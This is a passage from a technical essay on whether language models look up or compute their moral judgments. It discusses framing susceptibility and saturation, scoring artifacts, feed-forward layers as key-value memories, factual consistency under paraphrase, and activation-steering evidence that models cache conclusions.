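p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts log-odds into a probability. The susceptibility, m, measures how far the form of the question pushes the answer, in the same units as the stance. The decisiveness parameter, s, sets how sharply answers respond to stance. When s is small, even a slight stance in favour produces a nearly certain answer.

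The probability p₊ crosses 50% when θ = −m, and p₋ crosses 50% when θ = +m. If m is positive, every dilemma with a stance between −m and +m gets one majority answer under one question and the opposite under the other. Outside that range, the push still shifts the probabilities, but too little to change the majority answer. The log-odds of p₊ and p₋ differ by 2m/s however strong the stance is.

Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.1. A stance of 0.2 gives p₊ = σ(5), about 99%, and p₋ = σ(−1), about 27%, so b is 0.72. A stance of 0.9 gives p₊ = σ(12) and p₋ = σ(6), both above 99.7%, so b is almost zero. The table also shows a less decisive model with the same susceptibility.

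| Stance θ | b when s = 0.1 | b when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.15 |

The decisive model looks far more biased than the other model on balanced dilemmas and far less biased on lopsided ones, although m is 0.3 for both models. Its answers to the lopsided dilemmas are saturated, meaning that its probabilities are so close to 0% or 100% that a push has no visible effect. An experimenter who used only lopsided dilemmas would wrongly conclude that the decisive model is robust.

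A small b could be misleading for several of Huang's models. Gemini 3 Flash had an average word pull of only −0.06, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie for that model. Its fitted m/s for the word was −1.2, which would give a b of about −0.54 at an exact tie. For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was so small (0.03) that the dilemmas only loosely constrain m.

GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning is a better candidate for real robustness. Seventeen of the dilemmas were near a tie, where any effect should be easiest to see, and the estimate of m for the answer word was −0.03 (interval −0.12 to +0.09). But its verdict attachment with the coded answers was between +0.22 and +0.31, so it was robust only to word and position.

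Decisiveness is distinct from sampling temperature, since s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 across prompts that all ran at temperature 1. In two open-weight models, whose probabilities Huang could read directly, s also roughly halved when the models reasoned before answering, though the temperature stayed the same.

Huang tested the formula on ten new dilemmas, using values of m and s from Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the original set. The predicted word pull was −0.44, and the observed pull was −0.49. For position, the prediction was −0.37 and the result was −0.32. But the formula predicted individual dilemmas poorly, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and for position, assuming the old average would stay the same would have given a better prediction. The formula is therefore a reasonable explanation of why averages can mislead, but it can't yet reliably predict how a model will answer a particular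 question.

Saturation affects framing experiments in the same way as experiments on yes and no. Jev's choices on the disease problem hardly changed, although its probabilities moved by 34 percentage points. Saturation may also explain why wording had almost no effect on the patient confidentiality dilemma in Elkins and Chun's study, since a consensus in training text could make models strongly favor one answer.

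An unchanged answer is therefore even weaker evidence of retrieval when the case is lopsided. The earlier worked example gave frame-dependent computation an 80% chance of producing a shift. For a lopsided case the chance might be 10%, the same as for exact lookup, so an unchanged answer would not favour either explanation. Repeating the test could help, but it would take many runs, because with a stance of 0.9 in the example above, the less favourable wording would produce a dissenting answer only about once in 400 runs. It is more practical to use balanced cases, or to compare log-odds where the model's probabilities are available.

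### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

An experimenter can also create an apparent change by misreading the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research comes from such misreading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates per benchmark that changed the instructions and the answer format but not the task.

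They first scored the multiple-choice benchmarks with a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the listed options. This can go wrong if the model would naturally have begun its answer another way, such as with an explanation. For comparison, they had another language model check whether each written response matched the correct answer.

On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when answers were scored by comparing option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a model judged the written responses instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, the two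 methods agreed closely. The problem therefore seems to have been the rigidity of the scoring rules rather than the use of rules in general.

Huang's data contain the same kind of error. Haiku 4.5 often put a formatting character before its "+" or "−", and a strict reading recognised only 12% of these coded answers, while a more tolerant one recognised 97.5%. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6 gave 2,400 answers that the strict reading missed, nearly all of them a plain "yes" or "no" with emphasis marks and a full stop. Including them reduced the estimated pull towards "no" from −0.16 to −0.11.

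Hua and colleagues' criticism applies most directly to experiments that infer a verdict from the probabilities of a few letters or force the model to answer in one token. Hwang and colleagues' flip rates come from single-token answers, so it would be useful to check them against free-text answers.

Better scoring can't remove yes–no bias, because the answers are already clear. If a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes it, a more lenient judge will still record a conflict. Poor scoring doesn't explain the results of Zhang and colleagues either, since human raters who didn't know how the question was worded also found that the advice sounded riskier after a loss frame.

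Hua and colleagues also tested something different from framing, since their questions have correct answers and their templates don't use loaded words or reverse the question. They measured accuracy, so a switch from one wrong answer to another would not count as a change. Saturation may also explain some of the stability, because a small shift won't change the answer when a model strongly favors the correct one.

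Their check with human graders supports this. Gemma 2 answered 50 questions from each of the three multiple-choice benchmarks under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, where it is usually right, it got 86% of the questions either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, the figure was only 52%. Whether it answered correctly therefore depended on the template for nearly half of the GPQA questions, even when people did the scoring.

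## How a stored judgment could depend on wording

The argument from a changed answer also assumes that a stored judgment would be the same under any wording. That holds for a database that files each case under a number. But a language model finds a stored item by comparing patterns in its weights with a vector it builds from the prompt, and different wording produces a different vector.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

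A transformer's feed-forward layers, the machinery that works on one token position at a time, hold about two-thirds of its parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that each of these layers has almost the same form as a memory made of keys and values:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x, which researchers call the query, is the vector at one position. Each row of K is a key, a fixed pattern in the weights, and x · Kᵀ measures how well x matches each key. The function f typically turns negative matches into zeros. Each row of V is a value, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less. The layer multiplies each value by the match of its key and adds up the results. In these terms, the noise in a noisy key comes from the query, because a change in wording changes x but not the keys.

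To find out what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that best matched each one. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the passages for every key. In the lower layers most patterns were shallow, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards they mostly concerned meaning, and one key matched passages that were all about television shows but shared no particular words. Removing the last token of a passage also affected the match less in the upper layers. A judgment stored in the upper layers would therefore be less sensitive to rewording than one stored in the lower layers.

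These layers rarely retrieve a single item. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys. In at least 68% of cases, the top-ranked token in the layer's combined output was not the top-ranked token of any single value. To retrieve a stored judgment, therefore, one value would have to dominate the sum, or many values would have to agree on the verdict. The formula is the same whether the layer is looking up a judgment or computing one. Adding up the values is a lookup if they are verdicts on earlier cases, but a step in computing a judgment if they are considerations such as danger and loyalty.

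Researchers still use this picture, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer as a possible module for retrieving knowledge. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on made-up facts and found the facts in the vectors for the subjects' names. The feed-forward layer only selected the part of the vector relevant to the question. When they froze that layer and supplied suitable vectors for a new set of facts, the layer produced the right answers without retraining, which a lookup table could not do. Their evidence comes mainly from synthetic data, with only preliminary experiments on ordinary language models. Wording could matter on this account too, because the prompt still has to lead the model to the right vector and the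 right part of it.

### The condition for clean retrieval

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, worked out when a memory of this general kind returns one item and when it returns a mixture. A Hopfield network is a memory that stores patterns and responds to a query with the stored pattern most like it, or with an average of several similar ones. In the modern version, the output is a weighted sum of the stored values:

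output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βsⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the query and key i, and a larger β puts more of the weight on the best match. The weights wᵢ are a softmax, so they add up to one. Attention uses the same rule to draw on earlier positions in the prompt, which is how a model could read back a written conclusion. Feed-forward layers don't make their weights add up to one, but the softmax version is easier to analyse.

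Retrieval is clean when the stored patterns are far enough apart for the query's error. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern xᵢ as its similarity to itself minus its similarity to the nearest other pattern:

Δᵢ = xᵢ · xᵢ − max xᵢ · xⱼ, over all j ≠ i

They then prove a limit on how far the output can be from the pattern:

error ≤ 2(N − 1)M exp(−β(Δᵢ − 2dM))

N is the number of stored patterns and M is the length of the longest. For well-separated patterns, d is in practice the query's distance from pattern i. The error is small when Δᵢ is well above 2dM.

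Suppose two patterns of length 1 have a similarity of 0.5, so that Δ is also 0.5, and β is 10. If a rewording puts the query 0.1 away from the right pattern, the error is at most 0.10. At a distance of 0.2, the limit rises to 0.74. At 0.25 it is 2, the greatest possible distance between two such patterns, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything, though retrieval may still work beyond that point. When several stored patterns lie close together, the network can settle on an average of them. For cases with opposite verdicts, that average would be an intermediate verdict that no stored case contains.

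Something similar applies to facts in a transformer's feed-forward layers, according to Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They study the margin, meaning the score of the right answer minus the score of a rival. It consists of a signal from the right item plus cross-talk from all the others. For evenly spread keys, the margin in their construction is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

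where F is the number of facts, m the width of the layer, d the length of the vectors and C a constant. Storing more facts in the same layer thins the margin, and keys that crowd together thin it further.

Garcia and colleagues also placed a fact-storing layer behind a trained attention layer, which had to pick out the relevant token from junk tokens. The fact-storing layer held every fact once all the margins were above zero, but the two layers together became reliable only when the margins were well above zero, because attention passes on imperfect queries. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights even if the model fails to retrieve it for some prompts.

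### A lookup that reverses its verdict

Suppose a memory contains just two cases that resemble Dana's. In the first, a colleague should report a pilot who hides fainting spells, so the verdict on telling is +1. In the second, a sister should not tell her brother's employer about his medical history, so the verdict is −1. Let β be 10. The similarities in the table are invented.

| Question | Similarity to the pilot case (+1) | Similarity to the medical-history case (−1) | Weight on the pilot case | Output |
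|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should Dana warn the employer that a driver has had blackouts? | 0.90 | 0.60 | 95% | +0.91 |
| Should Dana tell the employer? | 0.78 | 0.74 | 60% | +0.20 |
| Should Dana disclose her brother's condition to his employer? | 0.70 | 0.80 | 27% | −0.46 |

All three questions concern the same act, and nothing in this memory weighs the danger on the road against the promise. Training fixed both verdicts before the model received Dana's case. The output still changes from a firm yes to a moderate no, so the premise that a stored judgment does not change with the wording is false for this kind of memory.

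The reversal doesn't depend on the details of the formula. With β at 50 instead of 10, the three outputs are +1.00, +0.76 and −0.99, so a higher β makes the memory blend the stored verdicts less but switch between them more abruptly. Without the softmax, multiplying each verdict by its similarity and adding the results gives +0.30, +0.04 and −0.10, which have the same signs. Reversal is ruled out only if every wording stays closest to the same stored item.

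With two stored cases, the weight on the first is σ(β(s₁ − s₂)), where σ converts log-odds to a probability. Haonan Huang fitted the same curve to yes/no answers, with the stance in place of the difference in similarity, s₁ − s₂, and the decisiveness parameter s in place of 1/β. A pure lookup would therefore also show large effects of wording near a tie and almost none far from it, so this pattern is not a sign that a model has weighed anything.

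A lookup of this kind can also respond to changed facts. If Dana's brother had gone five years without a blackout instead of one, the query would change, and so would the output. But the size of the output's change would depend on how closely the new text resembles the stored cases, not on how far the risk had fallen. Replacing "one year" with "five years" barely alters the text, so the output would usually change only a little, whereas a computed judgment might reverse.

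### Factual recall as a test case

Facts are better than judgments for testing how lookup behaves, because whether models store judgments is in dispute. Nobody can work out a footballer's birthplace from the footballer's name, so a model that answers correctly without searching must retrieve the fact from its weights, and wording can affect only how well it does so.

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in blanks. The test used 328 sentence patterns expressing 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on", each followed by a blank, express the same relation. The larger version of BERT gave the same answer in 61.1% of pairs of paraphrases, although it could choose only from a list of suitable answers. The answers matched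 in 65.2% of pairs for facts that it got right under at least one pattern, and in 48.1% for the rest. The true gap between known and unknown facts is probably larger, because a model that guesses differently each time has more chances to hit the right answer once, so some facts it only guessed are counted as known.

Consistency rose only slowly with model size. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) removed ambiguous entries from the test and found that the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters was 67% consistent and the one with 65 billion was 71% consistent. A model with only 330 million parameters scored 74% when it could search Wikipedia first. Finding the fact in a text seems to have made its answers less dependent on the question's phrasing.

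Paraphrasing still changes the answers of more recent chatbots. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning, and had the models always output the most probable token. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1's average accuracy under paraphrasing was within one percentage point of its original 38%. Yet for 30% of the questions, its responses to different phrasings received at least two of the three labels "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Some of these changes must reflect the model's willingness to answer rather than the fact it retrieved.

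Tasks that require computation showed the same problem. GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 15% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, although it solved 94% of them in their original wording. The smallest Qwen3 model had the study's highest rate of disagreement, 47.6%, on the same problems. Sensitivity to paraphrasing therefore doesn't indicate whether a model computed an answer or looked it up. GPT-4.1's lower rate on mathematics doesn't show that computed answers are steadier, either, because the answers of a model that is nearly always right can't vary much.

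Faghih and colleagues attribute the inconsistency on facts to knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. As evidence, they report that six of seven models gave more correct answers when made to paraphrase the question first, but most of those six also attempted many more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which looks more like extra guessing than better retrieval. GPT-4.1 is more convincing evidence, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and its incorrect ones hardly rose.

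A fact can also become harder to find when the question is part of a larger request. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) found that models may correctly answer when Einstein was born but get the date wrong when describing his life. Across 16 models, the short and long answers tended to agree when the two requests activated overlapping parts of the network, and this overlap predicted agreement with up to 78% accuracy. Noisy keys would produce this result, but so would any process that gives similar outputs for similar activations.

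### The same fact under another name

A paraphrase changes many things about a question at once. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) changed only the name of the person or thing in the question, so the right answer stayed the same. Their dataset, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. It combines 14,672 facts with 15,888 alternative names in three groups: aliases and abbreviations, spelling variants, and common errors.

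The first trial used an existing set of questions and Pythia-12B, an open model made for research. The questions were paired so that only the name used for the subject differed. In 23.7% of 14,489 pairs, the model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other. This figure understates the problem, because in most of the remaining pairs the model was wrong both times. The counts imply that it answered 7,106 questions correctly under the main Wikipedia title, but got 40% of those wrong under the other name. In 608 pairs, it was correct only under the alternative name. For example, the model said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly named soccer when the question called him Pepillo II.

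In the main experiment, all 13 models, including GPT-4o mini and an instruction-trained Qwen3 model, changed some of their answers when a question used a different name for the same entity. Their answers were mostly consistent across differences in punctuation, capitals and accents, such as "J M Coetzee" for "J. M. Coetzee". They were much less consistent across aliases and abbreviations, especially initials. Longer versions of a name changed fewer answers, perhaps because they often contain the familiar one. A second phrasing of the questions produced much the same pattern, so it isn't specific to one template.

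An alias may fail because the model lacks a fact, rather than because the key is noisy. David Guetta has also released music as Jack Back, and a model that never learned this can't connect the two names, however well its lookup works. Nishida and colleagues tried to check for this by asking Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged to the same thing. It averaged 52% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, and did no better on spelling variants, even though these changed its answers least. But it answered "no" for two-thirds of the true matches, so the check may mostly have measured a bias towards "no". Spelling variants test lookup more purely than aliases do, and they show that small changes to a name usually do little harm.

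The researchers then asked whether a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each name. They counted how often each name appeared in the training text of ten models, and how often the person or thing appeared under any name. If the copies were separate, only the count for the name in the question should matter for accuracy. If all names led equally well to one copy, only the total should matter. For alternative names, both counts usually mattered. In Pythia-12B, accuracy correlated at 0.15 with the total when they held the name's own count constant, and at 0.06 with the name's own count when they held the total constant. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the name's own count had the stronger correlation, at 0.11 compared with 0.07 for the total. For main titles, the name's own count added almost nothing beyond the total.

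These correlations are weak and come from only about 4,300 combinations of fact and name, but they suggest something between the two extremes. If lookup depended exactly on meaning, only the total would matter. A stored verdict on dangerous secrets might likewise be partly shared between "warn", "tell" and "disclose", and easier to retrieve with some of these words than others.

### How training text shapes the keys

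A language model can answer reworded questions about a fact more reliably if its training text stated the fact in varied ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using invented biographies of 100,000 people, each giving six facts such as birth date and employer. They trained a small model on the biographies, trained it further on questions about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. When the training text had one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy was 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

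To explain the difference, the researchers tested whether they could read a person's details from the model's activations at various points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, they couldn't read the employer's name until just before it appeared. The model had tied the employer to the preceding details, such as the date of birth and the university, rather than to the person, so a question that contained only the name lacked the details the model needed to recall the employer. The model still answered 33% of birth date questions correctly, because the birth date always came straight after the name. In the model trained on varied biographies, nearly all six details were readable as soon as the name appeared.

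Developers have since used this effect. *PASTA* (2026), a method for updating what a model knows, still begins by paraphrasing the new information. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved a model's answers about other people whose biographies did not vary, so a model can learn from well-covered cases what to use as a key.

This suggests that a model's keys for famous dilemmas should be better than its keys for obscure ones. Writers have retold the trolley problem with different people, vehicles and phrasings, so a model could learn to tie the usual verdict to the structure of the case. If a model had met a dilemma like Dana's in only one form, it might have tied the verdict to incidental features of that text. When the wording changes, exact lookup would still give the same answer to a famous dilemma, but lookup with a poor key could give a different answer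 to an obscure one.

### When wording decides between memory and the prompt

A question's wording can also affect whether a model answers from memory. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. "Warsaw" would come from the model's memory and "London" from the prompt. They compared five ways of asking: a question with a space for the answer, and four sentences to complete, which began "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

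Alibaba's Qwen3-14B preferred the remembered capital in 0% of 2,000 cases when the prompt asked a question, in 71% with the plain sentence, and in 95% with "Of course". Qwen3-32B went from 2% to 95%. In the much older GPT-2 models, the most and least favourable wordings differed by only 7 to 16 percentage points. In Pythia, the difference grew with model size, from 23 points to 90.

The phrases give the model reasonable hints. "Of course" introduces common knowledge, and a question straight after a statement resembles a reading test, where the right answer is whatever the passage contains. The percentages reflect only which of two capitals had the higher probability, so they may exaggerate how much the phrases changed the models' probabilities if most cases were near a tie. The researchers also gave chat models plain text without their usual chat format, so the same phrases might have less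 influence in an ordinary conversation.

This mechanism differs from a noisy key because the wording selects a source of information rather than an item within memory. It still matters for judgments, because "Surely Dana should tell?" might prompt a stock verdict about dangerous secrets, while "Given what her brother told her, should Dana tell?" might lead the model to work through the story.

### What noisy keys predict

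If models look up judgments with noisy keys, unfamiliar wordings should produce larger shifts. A familiar wording matches one stored item much better than the rest, so a small change in similarity has little effect on the output. In the two-case memory above, moving the similarities from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.88 and 0.62 lowers the output only from +0.91 to +0.86. An unfamiliar wording may match both items about equally badly. A change of the same size, from 0.50 and 0.46 to 0.48 and 0.48, then lowers the output from +0.20 to zero. The log-odds shift by 0.4 in both cases, so the unfamiliar wording's larger shift appears only in the output.

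Results on facts mostly agree with this prediction. Hagström and colleagues found that all the models they checked were less consistent when a pattern was unidiomatic but clear, as in "died at Edinburgh". *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) may be a counterexample, because models were no more consistent across paraphrases of sentences from their training data than across paraphrases of new ones. But a model can judge cause and effect from the sentence itself, so that test may not have involved much lookup.

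Rare items should also be harder to retrieve. Suppose training left ten copies of the medical-history case in the memory and only one of the pilot case. The ten copies share a key, so together they get ten times the weight of a single copy. With β at 10, the pilot case must be more similar to the question by 0.23 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by β) to get equal weight. The model would therefore retrieve a rare verdict only when the question's wording is close to the wording that accompanied the verdict in training.

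The correlations in RedirectQA fit this, since models were more accurate about people and things that the training text mentioned often. So do most of Fouilhé and colleagues' results, since 17 of 31 models relied on memory clearly more often for countries with common names. But Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, showed no such relationship. Its 36 trillion training tokens may have been enough for it to store even rare countries firmly. Alternatively, the researchers' estimate of how often each country appears may not match the model's training text.

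The third prediction is that wording should matter only when nearby stored cases disagree. If the pilot case and the medical-history case both had a verdict of +1, the output would be +1 under every wording, even one that matched both cases poorly. This prediction is hard to distinguish from that of frame-dependent computation, which predicts the largest shifts in finely balanced cases. People disagree most about those cases, so training text is likely to contain conflicting verdicts on them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs cases where the considerations are balanced but the familiar examples agree, or where the considerations are one-sided but the familiar examples disagree.

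### Why the shifts can have a consistent direction

The resulting shifts need not cancel out over many dilemmas the way random noise would, because a word such as "warn" has the same associations in every dilemma. If the word makes a question 0.05 more similar to stored cases where the verdict was to tell, and 0.05 less similar to those where it was to keep quiet, then with β at 10 it adds one to the log-odds of telling each time. Averaging over twenty dilemmas would make the effect clearer.

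Wording can shift even factual recall. The phrase "of course" moved Qwen3-14B towards the remembered capital for nearly every country in the set, although a model can't work out a capital city by weighing reasons. A consistent shift towards whatever the wording emphasises is therefore weaker evidence of frame-dependent computation than it appears. To be stronger evidence, the shift has to be in a direction that the considerations predict but the words' associations don't. An example would be a shift towards one verdict when a word usually associated with the other draws attention to a reason for it.

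### From facts to judgments

Several differences between facts and judgments suggest that looking up a judgment would be more sensitive to wording than looking up a fact. Most facts are attached to a name, and the name is in the question. Dana's case has no name that training text could have attached a verdict to, so the lookup key would have to come from the whole description, any part of which can be reworded. Texts are also far more consistent about where a footballer was born than about when to break a confidence, so a query that retrieves a different stored entry is more likely to return a different verdict.

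However, because there are few possible verdicts, many lookup errors would not change the answer. A model that retrieves the wrong footballer will usually name the wrong city, but if it retrieves the wrong dilemma, it still has a good chance of finding the same "yes" or "no" that is stored for the right one.

The experiments on facts give a rough idea of how often a lookup changes with the wording. Pairs of paraphrases produced different answers 39% of the time in the larger BERT and 29% in the largest LLaMA, and in 24% of pairs, changing a name altered whether Pythia-12B was right. The earlier worked example used a 60% chance that noisy keys would produce a shift. If that chance were 30% and the other figures stayed the same, a changed answer would raise the probability that the model computed its judgment from 50% to 69%, rather than to 56%. But those experiments used neutral paraphrases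 and names. People choose the words in a frame for their associations, so a frame should move a query further than a neutral paraphrase does, and the right figure for framing could easily be above 30%.

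## Evidence from inside the model

The experiments so far changed a prompt and recorded the answer. They can't distinguish between two processes that give the same answers, and a lookup with noisy keys can give much the same answers as a model that weighs considerations. When a model's weights are public, researchers can keep the prompt the same and change the activations instead. If changing the vector at one position changes the verdict, that vector has some influence on the verdict, and its position and layer suggest when the model computed it.

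### Reading activations and changing them

Probing means fitting a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, that predicts something such as the model's eventual answer from the activations at one position. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the answer moves in the expected direction. Patching means copying activations from one run into another. Swapping is patching between two cases that differ in the property under study, for example from a case where the model is unsure into one where it is confident.

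A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. Steering, patching and swapping change the model's processing, so they can show that the information affects the answer. But the model may not normally rely on activations that can change its answer. To test whether it does, researchers remove the information, for example by replacing the activations with an average over many cases. Removal can also mislead, because a model that carries the same information in several places may still perform well after losing one of them.

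### Confidence that a model works out before anyone asks

Kumaran and colleagues used these methods to test when a model computes its confidence in an answer. Their prompt contains a trivia question, the model's own short answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model gives its rating. On the just-in-time account, the model computes its confidence at the colon, from the question and the answer. On the cached account, it evaluates the answer while processing it, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it at the colon.

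Both accounts predict that steering at the colon will change the rating, but they make different predictions about the line break. Attention is causal, so at the line break the model has no information that anyone will ask for a rating. If the model works out its confidence just in time, the line break may carry information about the answer but no estimate of confidence, and steering there should not affect the rating. If the cached account is right, steering there should raise or lower the rating, and it should work in earlier layers than steering at the colon.

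The results for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, fit the cached account.

| Intervention | At the line break after the answer | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Rating rises or falls, most strongly at layers 21–25 | Rating rises or falls, most strongly at layers 30–35 |
| Patching one position after corrupting the answer | Partial recovery of the rating, with a peak at layer 25 | Almost complete recovery, after layer 30 |
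| Swapping with a case of the opposite confidence | Rating moves towards that of the other case, with a peak at layer 26 | The same, in later layers |

None of these interventions had an appreciable effect at the token just after the line break, which served as a control. Steering also failed at the position that produces the answer's first word, so the model doesn't seem to get its confidence from the process that generated the answer.

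In the patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other cases, and ratings fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations at one position and one layer at a time. The almost complete recovery at the colon means little, because late activations there directly produce the output. Recovery at the line break is more informative, although it was only partial. They expected partial recovery because the corrupted answer still affected every other position, but it could also mean that the model has other ways to compute its confidence.

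The swaps test whether the line break merely holds a copy of the answer. Giving a high-confidence case the line-break activations from a low-confidence case lowered its rating, even though its question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between two equally confident cases changed the ratings less and in no consistent direction.

Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention between selected positions, across twelve layers at a time, to trace the information's route. With a short prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed the rating in up to about 21% of cases. Blocking its attention to the question and the answer changed about 10%, no more than the control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer in earlier layers changed about 20%. This suggests that the information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the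 colon.

These effects are modest, since about four in five ratings stayed the same when the main route was blocked. With a longer prompt that put over a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon, blocking the direct route had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information travels through the tokens in between. But those tokens come after the request for a rating, so the blocking test can't rule out that some of the evaluation happens there. Some of it must still happen before the request to explain the steering and swapping results.

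The written conclusion also contains information beyond how readily the model produced its answer. A probe at the line break explained 38% of the variation in ratings, while six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10%. Probes also detected confidence at the control token, but steering there had no effect, so the presence of the information did not mean that the model used it.

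The line break played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on sets of mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Most of the findings also held for Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning. But removing the line break's information had little effect on that model, apparently because its reasoning tokens carried the same information. Kumaran and colleagues regard the cached route as dominant in these settings, but not the only one.

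### A changed fact and an unchanged decision

A written conclusion can also preserve the influence of a fact after someone has changed that fact. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) starts with the practical problem of updating the KV cache when one fact in a long prompt changes. Updating only the attention vectors cached for that fact and keeping the rest would take little compute.

In Li's main test, a prompt contains the rule that an order may be cancelled only if its status is "pending". Changing the status to "shipped" should change the decision from cancelling to refusing. Recovery measures how far an edit to the stored vectors produces this change. It is 0 if the model still acts on the old status and 1 if it behaves as though it had processed the new prompt from the start. The table also includes two related tests, in which recovery measures how far the decision followed the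 run that supplied the vectors.

| Edit to the stored vectors | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Update the status alone | −0.03 |
| Update the status and recompute everything after it | 1.0 |
| Reverse the rule by changing one word, and copy over only that word's vectors | −0.007 to 0.007 |
| Reverse the rule in the same way, and copy over the later tokens' vectors | 0.998 to 1.009 |
| Copy over later tokens from a run that reached the opposite conclusion | About 1.0 |

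The top two figures are for Llama 3.1 8B. Updating the status alone also had almost no effect in Gemma 2 9B (0.005) and only a small one in Mistral 7B (0.137).

The later tokens appear to contain a conclusion, not just a copy of the word "pending". Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which made the opposite action correct. The later tokens carried the whole reversal, which a copy of the status could not explain because it would have been identical in both runs. A copy of the changed word could still have explained it, but a probe could read the conclusion itself from these tokens about twelve layers before the model's decision was settled.

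Li also planted false conclusions. The status and the rule supported one action, while the later tokens came from a run that supported the other. The model followed the planted conclusion. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, most of the effect came from a few tokens, often punctuation and line breaks. Copying the eight most influential tokens produced 74% to 79% of the reversal, compared with at most 3.5% for eight random tokens. The difference was smaller in the other two model families, where the influential tokens produced 95% and the random ones 48%.

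In Qwen3-8B, updating the status alone had no effect when the model answered directly, but it produced full recovery when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning lets the model reread the status instead of relying on the earlier conclusion. This could weaken or strengthen framing effects, because a model that rereads Dana's story also rereads any loaded words in it. That may partly explain why reasoning made the models in Elkins and Chun's study more consistent on some dilemmas and less consistent on others.

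Li concludes that the fact itself drives less than 1% of the decision, but one of the paper's experiments, on Llama 3.1 70B, is an exception. Li edited a fact inside a block of information about the user. Updating the fact alone achieved 55% recovery without any written reasoning, compared with 94% for recomputing everything after it, so the model must have been using the fact fairly directly. The model also used the fact more directly when answering required little more than repeating it.

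A model may be less likely to reach an early conclusion about a story like Dana's. Li's prompts contain a rule that makes clear which fact matters and what follows from it, while Dana's story doesn't indicate whether the question will be about her duty to the employer, her brother's feelings or the law. Li's "later tokens" also extend up to the decision, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model reached its conclusion before reading the request. Kumaran and colleagues' results are better evidence that a model evaluates things without being asked, though in their case it evaluates its own answer.

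### A conclusion from the prompt is not a judgment from training

Both papers show retrieval within one prompt, which is not evidence that the conclusion was stored in the weights. Li's reversed rule is evidence against a stored conclusion. The status stayed the same while the correct action changed, so a fixed link in the weights between "shipped" and "refuse" could not have produced both decisions. The model had to combine the status with the rule. The case of confidence is less clear, because a model may rate an answer highly when its weights already link that answer strongly to the question. The evaluation would then depend on something close to lookup. Kumaran and colleagues show when the evaluation takes place, but not how much of it was already in the weights.

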